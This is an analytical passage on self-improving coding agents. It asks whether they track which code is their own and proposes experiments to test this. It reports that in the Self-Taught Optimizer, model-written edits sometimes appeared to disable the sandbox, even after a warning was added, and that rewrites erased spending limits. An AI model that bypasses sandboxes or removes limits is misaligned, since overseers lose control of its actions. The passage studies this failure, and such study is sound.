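The Self-Taught Optimizer gave GPT-4 the fewest hints. Zelikman and colleagues used one prompt template for every program, which calls the code a "solution" and does not say that this program is the one sending the request. GPT-4 could have worked it out, because the source code it received contained the template of the message it was reading. It is unknown whether it ever did, but it didn't need to. The running improver supplied its own source, so GPT-4 never had to find it. A rewrite was only text until the next round, so GPT-4 could not confuse a live program with a copy.

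GPT-3.5 wrote a rule that replaced random strings, which usually left a short solver intact and broke a long improver. This looks like a failure of prediction. To see the problem in advance, the model had to realise that the rule would soon be applied to the program that contained it.

Preservation is also hard to define. The GPT-3.5 improver that returned its input unchanged kept all of its own code but never improved anything again. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues compare a program that returns itself to a "quine", a program that prints its own source. They warn that such a stable program could just as well be one that seeks the worst solution, because only the seed makes their system prefer high scores to low ones. An agent that tracks its own code well therefore has to keep the right parts, which the code does not identify.

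Gödel Agent gave its model the most information about which code was its own. Yin and colleagues identified the model's class, module and main methods in the goal prompt, so the model did not have to work this out. They also forbade changes to function interfaces, so a model that leaves an interface alone may just be following instructions.

Python's standard way of showing the source of a function in memory looks up the text in the file the function came from, and a function patched in from a string has no such file. A program that patches itself must therefore keep the text of each patch, or it won't be able to read the source of the code it is running.

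It is also unclear what counts as the agent's own code. Yin and colleagues compare the language model to a brain and the code and tools to a body, and ask whether the model can understand that it is one part of the code being modified. But GPT-4o's weights were on OpenAI's servers, not in that code. The agent could read the program that called GPT-4o and a solver that called GPT-3.5. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot experiment also used different models for the two roles, with Claude making the edits and o3-mini working inside the edited agent. A model that edits code for another model has to predict how that other model will behave, and knowing its own habits may not help.

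An agent that can track its own code at the start may also lose that ability. Yin and colleagues suggest that as an agent grows more complex, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so a system that could at first inspect and improve all of itself may later be unable to. They cite earlier theoretical work for this conjecture but report no experiment on it. One could test it by repeating the prediction test on every tenth version and checking whether the answers get worse as the code gets longer.

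### Generic instructions in SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The prompts that Robeyns and colleagues print for SICA's working agents would suit any coding assistant. The main agent receives a problem statement and instructions to delegate it. The coding sub-agent is told to act as an experienced programmer, explore the project, find its documentation and conventions, make small changes and check for regressions. The paper does not print the instruction that starts a round of self-editing, which may well have identified the code as the agent's own.

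The logs contain little sign that the agent regarded its own code as special. The main agent opened a mathematics problem with "I'll orchestrate the solution to this problem" and a self-edit with "I'll help orchestrate the solution to this problem". The prompts were so generic that one would expect similar openings whatever the model had understood.

The only passage about self-editing in the printed prompts is the overseer's rule against testing a new tool through the agent's own running program. The rule guards against confusing the running program with a copy, a mistake that Robeyns and colleagues either saw or expected.

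SICA's input also contains a clue that could help an agent avoid the mistake. Each request to the model begins with tool documentation from the running program, and the files the agent has opened appear further down. Once the agent has rewritten a tool's file, the documentation, which still describes the old tool, should no longer match the file. In the one self-edit whose log the paper includes, the agent tested its new tool with a script and did not try to call it directly. That was correct, but it is impossible to tell from the log whether the agent understood why or was following an instruction.

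In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the division of labour left the agents little need to know which code was their own. The model o1, which diagnosed failures, read about "the coding agent" in the third person. The parent agent then received o1's proposal as a software issue, with the location of the code and some information about testing, which would have been enough for an outside programmer to do the job.

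Zhang and colleagues also gave o1 a summary of what a working agent needs, so this knowledge of what to preserve came from people. The requirements include one function that describes each tool and another that runs it, and a `forward` function in the main class as its entry point.

Claude could still have recognised the code as its own. Every request it received included a description of its editing tool, which said that an edit overwrites the entire file, and the same words appeared in the `tools` folder of the code it was editing. But its success in the experiment is not evidence that it did, because the task did not require it.

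### Two explanations for self-inflicted damage

An agent that destroys its own ability to edit may have failed to track which code was its own. If it had tracked which function it would run next, it would probably not have left out the line that starts the next round. The evidence for this reading is that when Gödel Agent stopped unexpectedly, as it did in 4 of 100 runs, it had typically been editing its own improvement module.

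On the other reading, these are ordinary programming errors that the same model would make in any repository. Misplaced brackets, missing imports and the misplaced "required" field that o1's instructions warn about are common in code of every kind. They do much more damage when the program containing them is also the one that has to fix them.

Gödel Agent's error handler caught most mistakes in the solver and let the run continue, but mistakes in the improvement module could end it. Nearly all the fatal errors would therefore be in that module even if the model were equally careless everywhere, so their location doesn't favour either reading.

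The rate is unremarkable too. Suppose an agent rewrites its improvement function twice in a run, and each rewrite has a 2% chance of a serious slip. The share of runs that end early is then

```
1 − 0.98²  ≈  4%
```

which matches the observed figure without any assumption about self-knowledge. Both inputs are invented, so the match proves nothing, but it shows that the result needs no special explanation.

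In the Darwin Gödel Machine, self-editing alone doesn't explain why the full system produced more children that could still edit code. The share was 51.3% in the full system, where each parent edited a copy of itself, and 32.5% when the starting agent rewrote its descendants. But agents also edited only themselves in the reduced system without an archive, and its share was no higher than 32.5%. The full system's advantage more likely came from better parents, since it mostly chose strong ones.

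SICA, whose overseer's prompt included a warning about self-editing, apparently never broke itself in 15 edits. The warning may not be the reason, because it concerns testing the wrong program, which is a different mistake from deleting a necessary tool, and because SICA differed from the Darwin Gödel Machine in many other ways.

Existing logs could help estimate the ordinary error rate. Each SWE-bench task comes with tests that passed before the change and must still pass after it, so one could count how often an agent breaks them in a project like Django, where a mistake doesn't disable the agent itself. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents broke Django about as often as they broke themselves, the second reading would be much more plausible. The comparison would be rough, though, because the agent's main file runs on every task, while a fault in Django may be in code that few tests run.

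### The same edit with and without the label

A cleaner experiment would give one model the same code and the same editing task many times and change only what it hears about the code. Four versions of the prompt would be enough:

1. No information about whose code it is.
2. "This is a copy of the program you are running in, and it will replace you."
3. "Another program will run this code next, and it must still be able to edit files."
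4. The statement in version 2, but about an agent that someone else wrote.

The tester would first remove names and tool descriptions that reveal which code is the agent's own. Each edited agent would then have to start, change a file and complete one more edit of its own code.

If the damage occurs because agents don't track which code is their own, version 2 should reduce it. Version 2 should mainly reduce errors that matter because the agent is editing itself, such as deleting its editing tool or omitting the call to the next round, and the number of misplaced brackets should stay about the same. If version 3 works as well as version 2, the model needed to know only what the code was for, not that the code was its own. Version 4 would show whether the label works even when it is false.

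A null result would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the errors are ordinary ones or that the model read the sentence and made no use of it. An experiment on the Self-Taught Optimizer shows that the second can happen. Zelikman and colleagues repeated their test of 10,000 rewrites per model with a warning in the code not to change the setting that kept candidate programs in a sandbox.

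| Model | Edits that seemed to avoid the sandbox, no warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning did not make the models less likely to bypass the sandbox, and the small increases could easily be due to chance. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a halving of GPT-4's rate. An automatic check searched each edit for two strings that suggest a bypass, so it missed subtler methods and may have flagged some harmless code. But this check doesn't require running a benchmark on 10,000 programs.

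Checking whether code still works takes more work than checking whether it contains a string. Detecting a drop in the Darwin Gödel Machine's breakage rate from about 49% to 39% would take about 380 edits with each prompt, nearly five times the 80 edits in its main run. This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the effect. If newer models break themselves in only 5% of edits, detecting a drop to 2.5% would take about 900 edits with each prompt.

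Another test would be to damage the agent and check whether it finds the fault. Robotics has a precedent from 2006, when Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a robot that continuously inferred a model of its own body and used it to recover after damage. The equivalent for a coding agent would be an editing tool that silently fails to make the edit one time in three. An agent that tracks which code is its own should begin to suspect the tool, while one that doesn't may keep rewriting the project it is working on.

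### A proposal for a built-in record of the self

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, July 2026) would give each agent a "self-model", a stored record that includes its identity and earlier versions, goals, abilities, limits, available tools and history. The agent would consult the record before acting and update it afterwards. Yang, who works at NextGen PlatformAI, defines self-awareness by functions like these, the first of which is identifying the running agent, and makes no claim about consciousness.

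The record is useful because services outside the agent's control, rather than the language model, would maintain its important parts. The agent's identity and permissions would come from signed files, its list of tools from a registry, and its abilities from test results. A careless self-edit could not erase these entries in the way that the Self-Taught Optimizer's rewrites erased its spending limits. If the record contained the paths of the running version and its intended successor, an agent could use it for two of the four abilities, finding its code and telling it from a copy.

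The model would still have to predict what its edits will do, because no record can list the effects of an edit that hasn't been written. The design's main safeguard here is to accept a new version only if it beats the old one by a set margin on unseen tasks and passes a safety threshold. This rule would catch the loss of an editing tool only if some of those tasks required editing. The design also keeps the evaluator, the audit log and the shutdown mechanism out of the agent's reach, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive and selection rule fixed.

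Yang calls this a position and systems-design paper and reports no implementation, so there is no evidence yet that an agent with such a record would break itself less often. The paper proposes benchmarks that compare an agent's reports about itself with facts that others have verified, which would test self-knowledge directly. A record that identifies the running code is close to version 2 of the prompt in the experiment above, so researchers could test that part of the design without building the rest.
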